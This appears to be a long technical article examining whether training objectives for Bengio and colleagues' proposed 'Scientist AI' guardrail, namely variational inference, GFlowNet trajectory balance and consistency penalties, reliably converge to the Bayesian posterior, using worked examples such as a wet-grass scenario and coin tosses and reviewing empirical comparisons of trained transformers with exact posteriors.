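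The log score produces a different error with the same restricted family. Its KL divergence averages over the posterior's probabilities instead of q's, so the best independent distribution gives rain 0.75 and the sprinkler 0.5. Both values match the posterior, but together they give "neither" a probability of 1/8, although it is impossible. For a guardrail, this error is better than false certainty about rain, at least for queries about one cause at a time.

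### GFlowNets and trajectory balance

A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) builds an object in steps and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score. If the objects are theories and the score is w, a perfect GFlowNet samples theories from the posterior. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues named GFlowNets among the methods that could train Scientist AI, because a training loss of exactly zero means the network has the desired probabilities. *Trajectory balance* is a common loss of this kind.

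Imagine a generator that starts with an empty explanation for the wet grass. It first adds either rain or the sprinkler, then either stops or adds the other cause. It can therefore reach "both" in two ways, depending on which cause it adds first. Each complete route is a *trajectory*. Three quantities enter the loss:

- The *forward probabilities* are the generator's probabilities of taking each step. Multiplied together, they give the probability of a trajectory.
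- The *backward probabilities* run from the finished object to the start. They divide credit for the object among the trajectories that lead to it, so for each object they add up to 1. For "both", we can give each order 1/2.
- Z is now a number that the network learns, instead of a sum that someone has to calculate.

Balance means that every trajectory satisfies

Z × (forward probability of the trajectory) = w(h) × (backward probability of the trajectory).

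The loss for one trajectory is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. It is zero if the two sides are equal, and positive otherwise.

Perfect balance gives the posterior, which we can show by summing the equation over all the trajectories that end at the same explanation h. The left side becomes Z times the probability that the generator produces h, and the right side becomes w(h), because the backward probabilities add up to 1. If we then sum over all explanations, the left side becomes Z, because the generator always finishes with one of them, and the right side becomes the sum of the products, 0.04. The learned Z must therefore be 0.04, and the generator must produce each h with probability w(h)/0.04, which is the posterior probability of h.

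In the wet grass example, the balanced generator adds rain first with probability 0.625 and then stops with probability 0.8. It adds the sprinkler first with probability 0.375 and then stops with probability 2/3.

| Trajectory | Z × forward probability | w × backward probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, stop | 0.04 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 |
| Sprinkler, stop | 0.04 × 0.375 × 2/3 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
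| Rain, then sprinkler | 0.04 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.005 | 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 |
| Sprinkler, then rain | 0.04 × 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.005 | 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 |

The two routes to "both" each have a probability of 0.125, which gives the required total of 0.25.

An untrained generator that makes each choice with probability 1/2, by contrast, gives every trajectory a probability of 0.25. Even if Z is already correct, the left side is then 0.01 in every row. "Sprinkler, stop" happens to balance, but "Rain, stop" is too rare by a factor of two, and the two routes to "both" are each too common by a factor of two. Each of these three trajectories has a loss of (ln 2)², or 0.48, so the average over all four is 0.36. Training lowers this average by making rain alone more likely and the combination less likely.

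We have some freedom in choosing the backward probabilities. If we gave 0.8 of the credit for "both" to the rain-first order and 0.2 to the other, the balanced generator would start with rain 70% of the time instead of 62.5%. It would still produce the three explanations with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The distribution over explanations is therefore unique, although the generator can reach it through different steps.

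Trajectory balance has two practical advantages over variational inference as described above. Its minimum is known to be zero, so an average loss of 0.36 shows that the generator is wrong. Training can also use trajectories from any source, not just those the generator tends to produce, so it can include hypotheses from the human literature, as Bengio had suggested. The optimum is still unique only if training covers every trajectory, because the loss does not measure errors on explanations that are never sampled.

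It also depends on w being right. A theory about the world usually leaves many details open, so calculating its likelihood means averaging over them. Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that the inference machine, the network that answers queries, could estimate this average. They expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation, which would lower those theories' weight. They see this as a benefit because it could lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules, where calculations from quantum physics require too much computation.

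Errors in the network's likelihood estimates change which distribution minimises the loss. If the network estimated w for rain alone as 0.01 instead of 0.02, a generator could reach zero loss by giving each of the three explanations a probability of 1/3. This optimum would still be unique, but it would not be P_n. The optimum would also change as training improved the likelihood estimates.

By 2025, researchers had not shown that these methods work at the necessary scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that experiments had covered only specialised theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. In the 2026 paper, they still list efficient approximation of the posterior as future work.

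### Penalising inconsistent answers

*Safety from Honesty* describes training as driven by the removal of inconsistencies, an idea Bengio and colleagues take from earlier work by co-author Oliver Richardson. A neural network that answers each query separately can easily give inconsistent answers. For instance, it might assign a probability of 0.75 to rain, 1/3 to the sprinkler being on if it rained, and 0.4 to both. The first two answers imply 0.25 for both. A simple penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the stated and implied values, here (ln 1.6)² ≈ 0.22. Calculating this penalty doesn't require knowing which of the three answers is wrong.

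Consistency alone does not identify the posterior. A predictor that gives each explanation a probability of 1/3 can assign 2/3 to rain, 1/2 to the sprinkler if it rained, and 1/3 to "both". These probabilities are consistent with each other, but so are those computed from any other probability distribution. The prior concentrated on nearly fair coins, which gave 0.518 for the next toss, is as consistent as the uniform prior, which gave 0.667.

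The objective therefore has to tie some answers to fixed values. For the wet grass, it needs the prior and likelihood of each explanation, and it must link them to the answers through Bayes' rule:

Q(wet) × Q(h | wet) = w(h) for each explanation h.

These equations alone do not determine the posterior, because they also hold if Q(wet) is 0.05 and the explanations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8. The objective must also require the three probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the explanations is true. Q(wet) must then be 0.04, and the probabilities must be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

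These equations are the same as trajectory balance for a generator that chooses an explanation in one step, with Q(wet) in place of Z. In this example, a consistency penalty with the right fixed values becomes a GFlowNet loss. But consistency penalties can also connect other kinds of queries, such as "did it rain?" and "was the sprinkler on, given that it rained?".

Inconsistency can also be measured between a prior and an observation. The prior gives wet grass a probability of 0.04, but someone has seen that the grass is wet. Among all distributions that are certain of wet grass, we can look for the one closest to the prior. For a distribution μ over the three explanations, the KL divergence from μ to the prior is

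Σ μ(h) ln [μ(h) / w(h)] = KL(μ ‖ P_n) − ln Z.

This is the negative ELBO, so it is lowest when μ is the posterior. Its lowest value is −ln 0.04, or 3.22 nats, which measures how surprising the observation was. Even at the posterior, this measure of inconsistency stays above zero unless the prior gave the observation probability 1.

The need for fixed values affects part of the safety argument. Scientist AI is meant to explain some of its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that if an explanation looks plausible but does not support its conclusion, its probabilities will be inconsistent and J will penalise them. This penalty would not catch an answer that follows correctly from reasons with the wrong probabilities, such as a risk assessment that starts by giving a dangerous mechanism too little weight. Only a comparison with the prior and the data can reveal this error, so the objective must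 connect every safety-relevant query to them, directly or through other queries.

### What each objective needs

| Objective | What must be computable | What must be sampled | Is the minimum known in advance? | What uniqueness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score on simulated tasks | The network's probability for the hidden outcome | Tasks, datasets and outcomes from the prior | No. It is the average entropy of the posterior predictive | The simulation covers every relevant context, and the network can represent the posterior predictive |
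| Variational inference (minus the ELBO) | w for any sampled hypothesis, and its probability under q | Hypotheses from q | No. It is −ln Z | The chosen family contains the posterior |
| Trajectory balance | w for any finished object, and the forward and backward probabilities of a trajectory | Trajectories from any source that covers them all | Yes, zero | Training covers every trajectory, w is correct, and the network can represent a balanced generator |
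| Inconsistency penalties on equations | Both sides of each equation, including the fixed prior and likelihood values | Equations that link queries | Yes, zero, if all the equations can hold together | The equations tie every query to the prior, the likelihood and the data |

The log score is the natural choice when a problem can be simulated but its likelihoods cannot be calculated. If w can be calculated for a given theory but datasets resembling D_n cannot be simulated, one of the other objectives is needed. The 2025 design uses both kinds. It trains the network that generates theories with a GFlowNet or a similar method, then trains the inference machine on simulations from those theories.

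None of the four yet provides the objective J that Bengio and colleagues require. Each has a proof that its optimum is unique, but the proof assumes that the designer can simulate the world, calculate the likelihood of a theory about it, or write down enough equations to connect all the queries. These assumptions are easy to satisfy for a coin or a wet lawn, but satisfying them is most of the difficulty for statements about the whole world.

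### Does unlimited synthetic data leave only a computing problem?

Ordinary training can run out of data. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that their inference machine would not, because the world model could simulate as many training examples as the available computing power allowed. They concluded that a larger network would always perform better and that progress was "only limited by computation, not by data".

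Approaching a posterior fixed by existing data takes more computation but no new observations. The board game Go is a good example. A page of code can state its nine rules, yet perfect play is far beyond any computer. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games it generated from the rules, without more human games. Müller and colleagues likewise found that their networks came closer to a known posterior as they trained on more simulated datasets.

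But more simulated examples reduce only part of the error. Hülskamp and colleagues divide the expected KL divergence between a prior-data fitted network and the posterior predictive into three parts:

- *Estimation error* comes from training on a finite number of simulated datasets. Theory predicts that it falls in proportion to one over that number, so ten times as many datasets should leave a tenth of the error.
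- *Approximation error* remains if no setting of the network's weights gives the posterior predictive. The insect predictor with its spread fixed at 2 cm has this error, and unlimited simulations would not remove it. A larger or more flexible network might.
- *Optimisation error* arises when training fails to find the best weights the network could have. Hülskamp and colleagues note that neither a larger network nor longer training is guaranteed to reduce it.

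The first part of the 2025 claim is sound, and the second is plausible because more computing power allows larger networks, but the third is unproven. Binz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no theorem guaranteeing that training would find the optimum, although similar networks often came close in practice. Hülskamp and colleagues found that some error persisted as they made the networks larger, especially in situations that were rare under the prior. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues themselves assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will receive, and do not derive this from the objective.

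The network still has to generalise in rare situations. In the coin simulation, seven heads appear in one round out of eleven, so the training data includes many examples. A context with a prior probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion rounds. If the context includes a long document, the simulation will almost certainly never produce the same one twice, so the network must generalise from other simulated cases. Its designers can always generate more cases, but generating enough may be infeasible.

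The largest gap in the argument is that Go's rules were known, while Scientist AI has to learn its world model. Suppose the world model were fitted to the wet-grass example by variational inference with the independent family. It would give rain a probability of 1, so every example it simulated would include rain. If an inference machine were trained on those examples, its estimate of the probability of rain would approach 1 as it trained on more of them. Its loss on the simulated data would be very low, even though the posterior probability of rain is 0.75.

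Bengio and colleagues warn of a version of this danger, in which a system trained on simulations from an overconfident maximum-likelihood world model may find "false treasures" that do not exist in reality. They propose a Bayesian world model instead, but the wet grass example shows that an approximate Bayesian method can also produce false certainty. Unlimited synthetic data will lead the inference machine to the right posterior only if the world model already samples theories in the right proportions, and no number of its own simulations can show whether it does.

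## Why a low loss does not single out one predictor

Suppose a developer trains a predictor on a million equally weighted queries, scores each answer by its KL divergence from the posterior's, and gets an average score 0.001 nats above the minimum. That gap is smaller than the 0.0026-nat penalty for answering 0.70 instead of the correct 0.667 in the coin problem. The *near-optimal set* contains every predictor whose objective is within some small distance of the minimum, here 0.001 nats. It includes the posterior, but also predictors whose answers differ greatly from the posterior's on some queries.

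An average of 0.001 nats over a million queries is a total of 1,000 nats. If the posterior's answer is 0.5 and the predictor's is 0.01, the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats.

The total therefore allows 619 such answers if all the others are exact, and there are about 10²²⁵³ ways to choose which queries get them. A very different predictor has about the same loss. If the posterior's answer to every query were 0.5, this predictor could answer 0.478 every time, a difference too small to notice.

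Underestimating a small risk adds even less to the loss. Reporting a 5% chance of harm as 0.1% adds 0.148 nats, so the same total allows more than 6,700 of these mistakes. Further training reduces the possible number of mistakes only in proportion to the loss. An average of 0.00001 nats still allows six answers of 0.01. To rule out even one, the developer would need an average below 0.0000016 nats.

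In this count, each answer can vary independently. A real network computes all its answers from shared weights, so it probably cannot produce most of those 10²²⁵³ patterns. If the objective penalizes inconsistency, an isolated mistake also incurs a larger penalty, because it conflicts with every answer linked to it. Mistakes that agree with one another avoid much of that penalty. The count covers the predictors that a low loss permits, and something other than the loss has to determine which of these predictors training finds.

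### Different answers at zero loss

If training skips part of the problem, more than one predictor can reach a loss of exactly zero. In the wet grass example, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.02 for rain alone, 0.01 for the sprinkler alone and 0.01 for both. Consider a generator that picks an explanation h in one step, with probability q(h), and is trained until Z × q(h) equals the product for h. If training never samples the explanation "both", only two equations remain, and many generators satisfy them.

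| Rain alone, sprinkler alone, both | Learned Z | Z × q for rain alone | Z × q for sprinkler alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (the posterior) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.067, 0.033, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All three rows have zero loss, because the learned constant Z absorbs the difference. "Both" can have any probability a below 1, as long as Z is 0.03/(1 − a). The posterior probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.5, but the second generator gives 0.33 and the third gives 0.93. Knowing that the true Z is 0.04 would show that these two generators are wrong, but Z is the sum that the method was designed to avoid calculating.

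Sampling from the generator itself would correct the third generator but not the second. The third would produce "both" nine times out of ten, so training would quickly correct its error. The second would never produce it. Even if the second gave "both" a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, the loss of about 385 on that answer would add only 0.0000004 to the average over all samples. Missing a hypothesis in this way is the error Bengio feared most in 2024.

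### When a falling loss implies convergence

Bengio and colleagues require every answer to approach the posterior's as the loss approaches zero, but a unique minimum is not enough to ensure this. Take a single query whose posterior answer is 2/3, and a network whose output q always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The objective

J(q) = (1 − q)(q − 2/3)²

is zero only at 2/3 among the outputs the network can give. But it also falls towards zero as q approaches 1. An answer of 0.99 scores 0.001, better than the 0.014 for an answer of 0.5, and training that started near 1 could lower the loss forever while moving away from the posterior.

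Extending the formula to q = 1 gives a second zero there. A designer could formally restore uniqueness by defining J(1) to be 1, but the network would still drift. *Lower semicontinuity* excludes such jumps. It requires that when a sequence of predictors converges on every query, the limit's loss is no higher than any value that their losses keep coming arbitrarily close to.

If the loss is lower semicontinuous over predictors with answers in the closed range from 0 to 1, a unique minimum does imply convergence to the posterior on every query as the loss tends to zero. Suppose the loss tends to zero but the answers to one query differ from the posterior's by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. Since all answers lie between 0 and 1 and the queries are countable, some infinite subsequence of those predictors converges on every query. Its limit still differs from the posterior on that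 one query, but lower semicontinuity gives it a loss of zero, which contradicts uniqueness. Weighted sums of squared errors or KL divergences are lower semicontinuous, so the result applies to these usual objectives, provided every query has positive weight.

Even when predictions converge on each query separately, the largest error across queries may not shrink. Number the queries 1, 2, 3, ... and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Let the k-th predictor be exact everywhere except on query k, where it answers 0.01 instead of 0.5. Its loss is 1.61/2ᵏ, which is 0.0016 for the tenth predictor and about 1.5 millionths for the twentieth. The loss tends to zero, and only the k-th predictor is wrong on query k, so the predictions converge on every query. Yet every predictor has an error of 0.49 on one query, so no bound that shrinks with the loss holds for all queries at once.

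Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, so the set of queries is finite if the vocabulary is finite. Convergence on each query then eventually brings the largest error down. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. If each had equal weight, ruling out one answer of 0.01 would require a loss below about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ nats.

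The definition of convergence also sets no rate, so training can satisfy it whether it corrects an answer after a thousand steps or after 10¹⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when someone tests it in a new regime.

### Sources of posterior error

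Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, treats approximation error as the normal case, so training can only aim for the function the network can express that is closest to the posterior predictive. The distance between the trained weights and their best setting shrinks as one over the square root of the number of simulated datasets. This agrees with the faster rate that Hülskamp and colleagues gave for the KL divergence, because the loss near its minimum grows with the square of that distance.

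A predictor with one adjustable number, λ, shows how approximation error behaves. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability λ(h/n) + (1 − λ)/2, a mixture of the observed frequency and one half. Under the uniform prior, the exact posterior predictive has this form with λ = n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 for ten tosses and 0.98 for a hundred. A predictor with λ tuned to ten tosses gives the correct 0.667 after seven heads in ten. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it still gives 0.667, but the posterior predictive is 0.700. With more tosses, its predictions vary less because the observed frequency fluctuates less, but they converge to the wrong value.

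Nagler found a similar pattern in TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tabular data. Its developers had trained it on simulated tables of up to 1,023 rows, and its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler tested it on 500 datasets simulated from a known rule with five input variables, and compared its predictions with the true probabilities. The variance of the predictions across datasets fell in proportion to one over the number of rows. The bias, the error that remains after averaging over datasets, fell until about 1,000 rows but did not vanish.

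Nagler traces this to the architecture. To remove the bias for a wide range of possible rules, a predictor must eventually rely only on rows close to the one it is predicting. The network's attention mechanism gives similar rows more weight but never reduces the influence of distant rows to zero. When Nagler passed the network only the nearest rows, the bias continued to fall beyond 1,000 rows, though variance rose slightly. Better accuracy on large tables was therefore not evidence that TabPFN was approaching a posterior, and Nagler saw no reason to expect it to behave like one at table sizes absent from its training. The experiment used an early version of TabPFN, but Hülskamp and colleagues found in 2026 that some error persists in larger networks, which suggests that capacity remains a problem.

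*Amortisation* adds its own error because the same weights must serve every query. The predictor with one adjustable number could be exact at ten tosses or at a hundred if someone retuned λ each time, but training it once for both sizes forces a compromise. *Position* (2025) notes that developers fit the network to each prior only once. A hard query therefore gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length, unless the designers add some at run time.

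Developers also stop before training has found the best weights. Nagler notes that large prior-data fitted networks are usually trained on each simulated dataset only once and never reach the maximum of their training score. Stopping early reduces accuracy most on rare queries. If a network stored a separate log-odds value for each query, the average training signal on that value would be the query's weight times the error in its answer. A query with a weight of one in a million would then need about a million times as many steps as one that appeared in every step. Sharing network weights across queries can help, because the network may learn the rare answer from similar common ones, but it can also spread a mistake from one query to others.

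*Query coverage*, the weight that training gives to each kind of query, therefore affects the errors even when every query has some weight. Bengio and colleagues want queries about harm to have a minimum share of the weight. Suppose that share is 10%, spread evenly over a million such queries. Each then has a weight of one in ten million, and an overall excess loss of 0.001 nats allows about 6,200 answers of 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5. The queries people ask after training may also come in different proportions. If a kind of query makes up one in 10,000 training queries, answering all of them this badly adds only 0.00016 nats to the loss. If the same kind makes up a tenth of the queries people ask after training, a tenth of the answers they get are badly wrong.

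One remedy is to simulate dangerous situations more often. When the network is trained with a log score on simulated tasks, this changes the prior as well as the coverage, so the network also learns that such situations are common. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that a prior set in this way can bias estimates of cause and effect. To keep the original target, the designer has to give the extra examples proportionally less weight in the loss. The network then trains on more varied examples of danger, but their total weight in the loss is unchanged.

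Scientist AI could use more computation on a query by sampling explanations. A network called the *Explainer* proposes hidden facts that might bear on the query, the predictor samples whether they are true, and the system averages the resulting answers. Suppose harm is certain under a mechanism with a 1% posterior probability and impossible otherwise. With 100 samples from the exact posterior, the chance that none includes the mechanism is 37%, and in that case the estimated risk is zero. With 1,000 samples, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. But if the Explainer never proposes the mechanism, more samples may not help.

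The last source, numerical precision, is the easiest to fix. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if an answer is released with the log-odds if it is withheld. Suppose releasing the answer raises the posterior probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the system stores probabilities as 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest value above zero is about one in 65,500. The system stores both probabilities as this value, so the tenfold increase disappears. Storing the log-odds directly, or using more digits, would avoid the problem.

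### What selects among near-optimal predictors

When many predictors have nearly the same loss, the details of training determine which one the developer gets. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might have log-odds of a + b for one query and a − b for another. If training includes only the first query, whose posterior answer is 2/3, the loss is zero whenever a + b = ln 2, or 0.693. The network's answer to the second query then depends on training choices that are not part of the objective.

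| Training set-up | Final a and b | Answer to the untrained query |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 and take equal steps | 0.347 and 0.347 | 0.50 |
| a starts at −1 and b at 1 | −0.653 and 1.347 | 0.12 |
| Both start at 0, but b takes steps ten times as large | 0.063 and 0.630 | 0.36 |
| The network has no b | 0.693 | 0.67 |

The second row changes the initialisation, the third the optimiser and the fourth the architecture. In the first two rows, gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts, so the difference between them keeps its starting value. Training longer would not help, since the loss is already zero. Giving the second query a tiny weight would make the optimum unique again, but the network's answer would still depend mostly on its initialisation for a long time.

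Real networks have billions of weights, and their training involves more chance. Bengio and colleagues represent training as a probability distribution over runs, which vary with the initial weights, the order of the data and the noise in each update. They expect training to favour some predictors over others with similar losses because of properties such as the size of the gradients and the curvature of the loss. They also note that starting the log-odds near zero makes very low initial estimates of harm less likely. Whether any of the predictors that training favours would be dangerous requires a separate argument.

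Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem *underspecification* in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The networks in a group scored almost the same on ordinary test data but differed more on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data. These networks were ordinary classifiers, not trained to match a posterior. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed a related test of their own predictor, in which they would train it repeatedly from independent starting points and search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. They report no results from this test.

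### Why some queries stay hard

More computing power reduces several of these errors, but it has limits. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities, is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is also NP-hard, even if the answer only has to be within a fixed error of less than one half of the true probability.

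A puzzle shows why a rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one. A panel has 300 switches, and a coin toss sets each one on or off. A bell rings if the switches obey every rule on a long list, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 90 is on". It also rings if its wiring fails, which happens with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The bell has rung, and the question is whether the wiring failed.

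If no setting of the switches satisfies all the rules, the wiring must have failed, so the posterior probability of failure is 1. If at least one setting does, the bell had at least a 2⁻³⁰⁰ chance of ringing, so the posterior probability of failure is at most 2⁻³⁰⁰. Any answer within 0.49 of the posterior probability is therefore enough to determine whether some setting satisfies all the rules, which is one of the hard puzzles.

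Amortised training does not avoid this limit, because a trained network is a program with a fixed running time. If moderate-sized networks could answer all such queries, moderate-sized circuits could solve all the puzzles, which complexity theorists also think unlikely. No practical predictor is likely to come close to the posterior on every query that people can write down.

However, the theorems concern the worst case and don't establish how often hard queries arise. Inference is fast, even with many variables, when the links between them form a tree. If a query has no condition attached, about 18,400 simulated runs of a causal model are enough to estimate its probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many variables the model has.

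Simulation requires many more runs when a query has a condition, because only the runs in which the condition holds are useful. If it holds in one run out of a thousand, the same precision takes about 18 million runs. Every query to Scientist AI has the whole dataset as a condition, and a model's chance of reproducing all those records is extremely small. This rules out the simplest way of answering its typical queries, though it doesn't prove that they are hard.

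A predictor that cannot solve a hard query can still avoid false confidence. Suppose it gets 2,000 queries like the one about the bell and cannot tell them apart, and the posterior's answer is close to 1 for half of them and close to 0 for the rest. Its best answer to each is 0.5, which gives an excess loss of 0.69 nats per query. If it matches the posterior exactly on the rest of a million queries, its average excess loss is 0.0014 nats. The predictor that answered 0.01 on 619 queries where the posterior says 0.5 had a lower average, 0.001 nats, so a developer who chose between the two by loss would pick the one that gives confident wrong answers.

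## How close trained approximations come to known posteriors

A network with a low average loss can still give confident wrong answers, but training might seldom produce them. Researchers can check this on problems where a program can compute the exact posterior. They train a network on data simulated from the prior, then compare its answers with the program's. Most recent comparisons measure the gap between the two in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). A network that answers 0.44 whenever the posterior is 0.5 has a gap of about 0.01 bits.

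### Gaussian processes and Monte Carlo references

A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A few matrix calculations give the exact posterior, so Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes to test their prior-data fitted networks. After two observed points, the network's mean and confidence band were so close to the exact ones that the plot needed arrows to mark the differences. On datasets of up to 2,000 points, the network's log score was very close to the exact posterior's.

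If the smoothness and scale of the functions are also unknown, no formula gives the posterior, but the log score can still rank methods. The network scored better than a method that settles on the single best smoothness and scale, and was more than 200 times faster. It also scored better than NUTS, a Monte Carlo method that draws samples from the posterior, and was at least 1,000 times faster. NUTS would approach the exact answer if it ran for long enough, so this result compares the methods only under limited computing time. Müller and colleagues found a larger advantage for small Bayesian neural networks, which have a prior over their weights. There the trained network matched NUTS's score in about one ten-thousandth of the time.

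A long Monte Carlo run can also serve as a nearly exact reference. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Reuter and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated regression problems and on data drawn from overlapping clusters. The transformers often matched the Monte Carlo posteriors or came near them. They often stayed close even when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

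Earlier work had found similar results for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Binz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues as an example. Binz and colleagues' own recurrent network also closely matched the exact predictions in the insect-length problem.

### Transformers on simulated sequences

More recent work measures the gap one symbol at a time. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on six kinds of simulated sequence, the simplest being coin tosses. One network trained on coins with a uniform prior over the probability of heads, and another on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, both equally likely. After seven heads in ten tosses, the first network should give heads a probability of 0.667 on the next toss. The second should give 0.798, because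 the data make the 80% coin 256 times as probable as the 20% coin.

Both networks closely matched their own posterior at every bias and length tested. Feder and Urbanke then gave both networks the same sequences from the 20% and 80% coins. For the exact predictors, total loss over 256 tosses was 2.290 bits lower with the two-coin prior than with the uniform prior. The difference between the trained networks was almost the same, at 2.293 bits.

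The other sequences used 16 or 64 symbols, and the probabilities of the next symbol depended on the current one. Each sequence had its own table of these probabilities, with one row for each current symbol. In one family, the rows shared an unknown preference for certain symbols, so a Bayesian could use what followed one symbol to predict what would follow another. An eight-layer transformer came within 0.007 bits of the exact predictor during the first 64 symbols, and within about 0.005 bits after 256 and 1,024 symbols.

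The shared preference matters most when the current symbol has just appeared for the first time, because the sequence then contains no direct evidence about what follows it. In the setting with the most uneven rows, after 64 symbols, a predictor that used only symbol counts did 0.211 bits worse than the exact predictor, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse, with a standard error of 0.011. In a control family whose rows had no common preference, the transformer gave every symbol nearly the same probability, which is correct. These results are encouraging for queries that lack direct evidence, although first appearances were common in training.

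Sometimes a network must also infer which family of problems it faces. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors, one that weighs several families and one that is given the right family in advance. The transformer's error stayed close to the first predictor's and approached the second's as the number of examples grew. With noisier data, the exact posterior needs more examples to rule out the wrong families.

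Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, used problems whose posteriors have simple formulas. In one, a secret code gives each of 20 symbols a different replacement. Once the network has seen 15 of the replacements, the exact posterior for a new symbol gives each of the five unused ones a probability of 0.2. The code changes with every sequence, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so memorising them would not help. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats on new symbols, similar to assigning a probability of 0.48 to an event whose posterior probability is 0.5.

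On a regression problem with three unknown coefficients and six examples, the divergence was 0.034 nats, about the same as answering 0.37 when the correct probability is 0.5. The regression network was smaller and was trained for a third as many steps, so the difference may not come from the problem itself. A network of the same size without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier parts of its input, had a divergence of 0.22 nats.

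The figures that Agarwal and colleagues report are not precise enough to support their description of such results as exact inference. For the secret code, they also report an average total variation distance of 0.027. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence is 0.0008 nats, the average distance can be at most 0.020. Either the two averages cover different predictions or one of them is wrong, so the figures are safer to read as orders of magnitude.

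### Longer sequences and altered sources

A small gap between a network's output and the exact posterior under training conditions can grow quickly under other conditions. Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers to track a hidden state with five possible values. At each step the state changes at random and produces a visible symbol. The relevant probabilities are given at the start of the sequence. The researchers compared the entropy of the network's output distribution with that of the exact posterior. This is a weaker test than comparing the distributions directly, since two different distributions can have the same entropy.

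Training used sequences of 20 steps, and testing used longer ones. A variant was also trained with attention switched off in its top two layers.

| Steps | Average entropy error, full transformer (bits) | Average entropy error, variant (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Both networks would pass a test at 20 steps with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. At 50 steps, the full transformer is still fairly accurate, but the variant's error is most of 2.32 bits, the entropy of five equally likely states. So trained predictors can nearly agree on the training distribution and still differ greatly outside it.

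Feder and Urbanke changed the source of the data instead of its length. In one of their families, each of the 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers evolve independently. A predictor that uses this independence can learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table. After training a transformer on such sequences, they shuffled the labels, so that the two numbers it had learned to associate with each symbol no longer evolved independently.

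The training prior excludes these shuffled sources, so even the exact Bayesian predictor cannot learn them. In one setting, after 1,024 symbols, it lost 2.299 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer lost 2.309 more. Almost all of the transformer's extra loss therefore comes from the mismatch between the prior and the source. The similar losses do not prove that the two predictors made the same predictions, because outside the training prior the difference between their losses is not a KL divergence and can be negative.

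In another test, one or both of the 8 × 8 tables changed without warning after 256 symbols. The exact predictor assumes that the tables stay fixed, so the old data kept distorting its predictions long after the change. The transformer's loss jumped and then declined in the same way. When both tables changed, the extra loss after 1,024 symbols was 0.350 bits, close to twice the extra loss from changing one. As Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that handles the two numbers separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The match with the exact predictor's whole loss curve is better evidence that the transformer had learned the posterior.

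According to these tests, someone who can compute the posterior can predict how a network used as a guardrail will fail when the world changes, but the network will also have the failures that the prior causes.

### Which prior the network learns

A designer may train a model on a different prior from the one they intended. If a simulator generates every training problem from a fixed list of hypotheses, the optimum is determined by the prior over that list, even if the designer drew the list from a broader distribution.

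In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues compared trained models with two exact posterior means on regression problems with eight unknown coefficients. They drew a list of coefficient vectors from a normal distribution and built every training problem from a vector on the list. The posterior mean that uses the list as its prior has the lowest training loss. The one that uses the original normal distribution as its prior is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the estimated coefficients towards zero.

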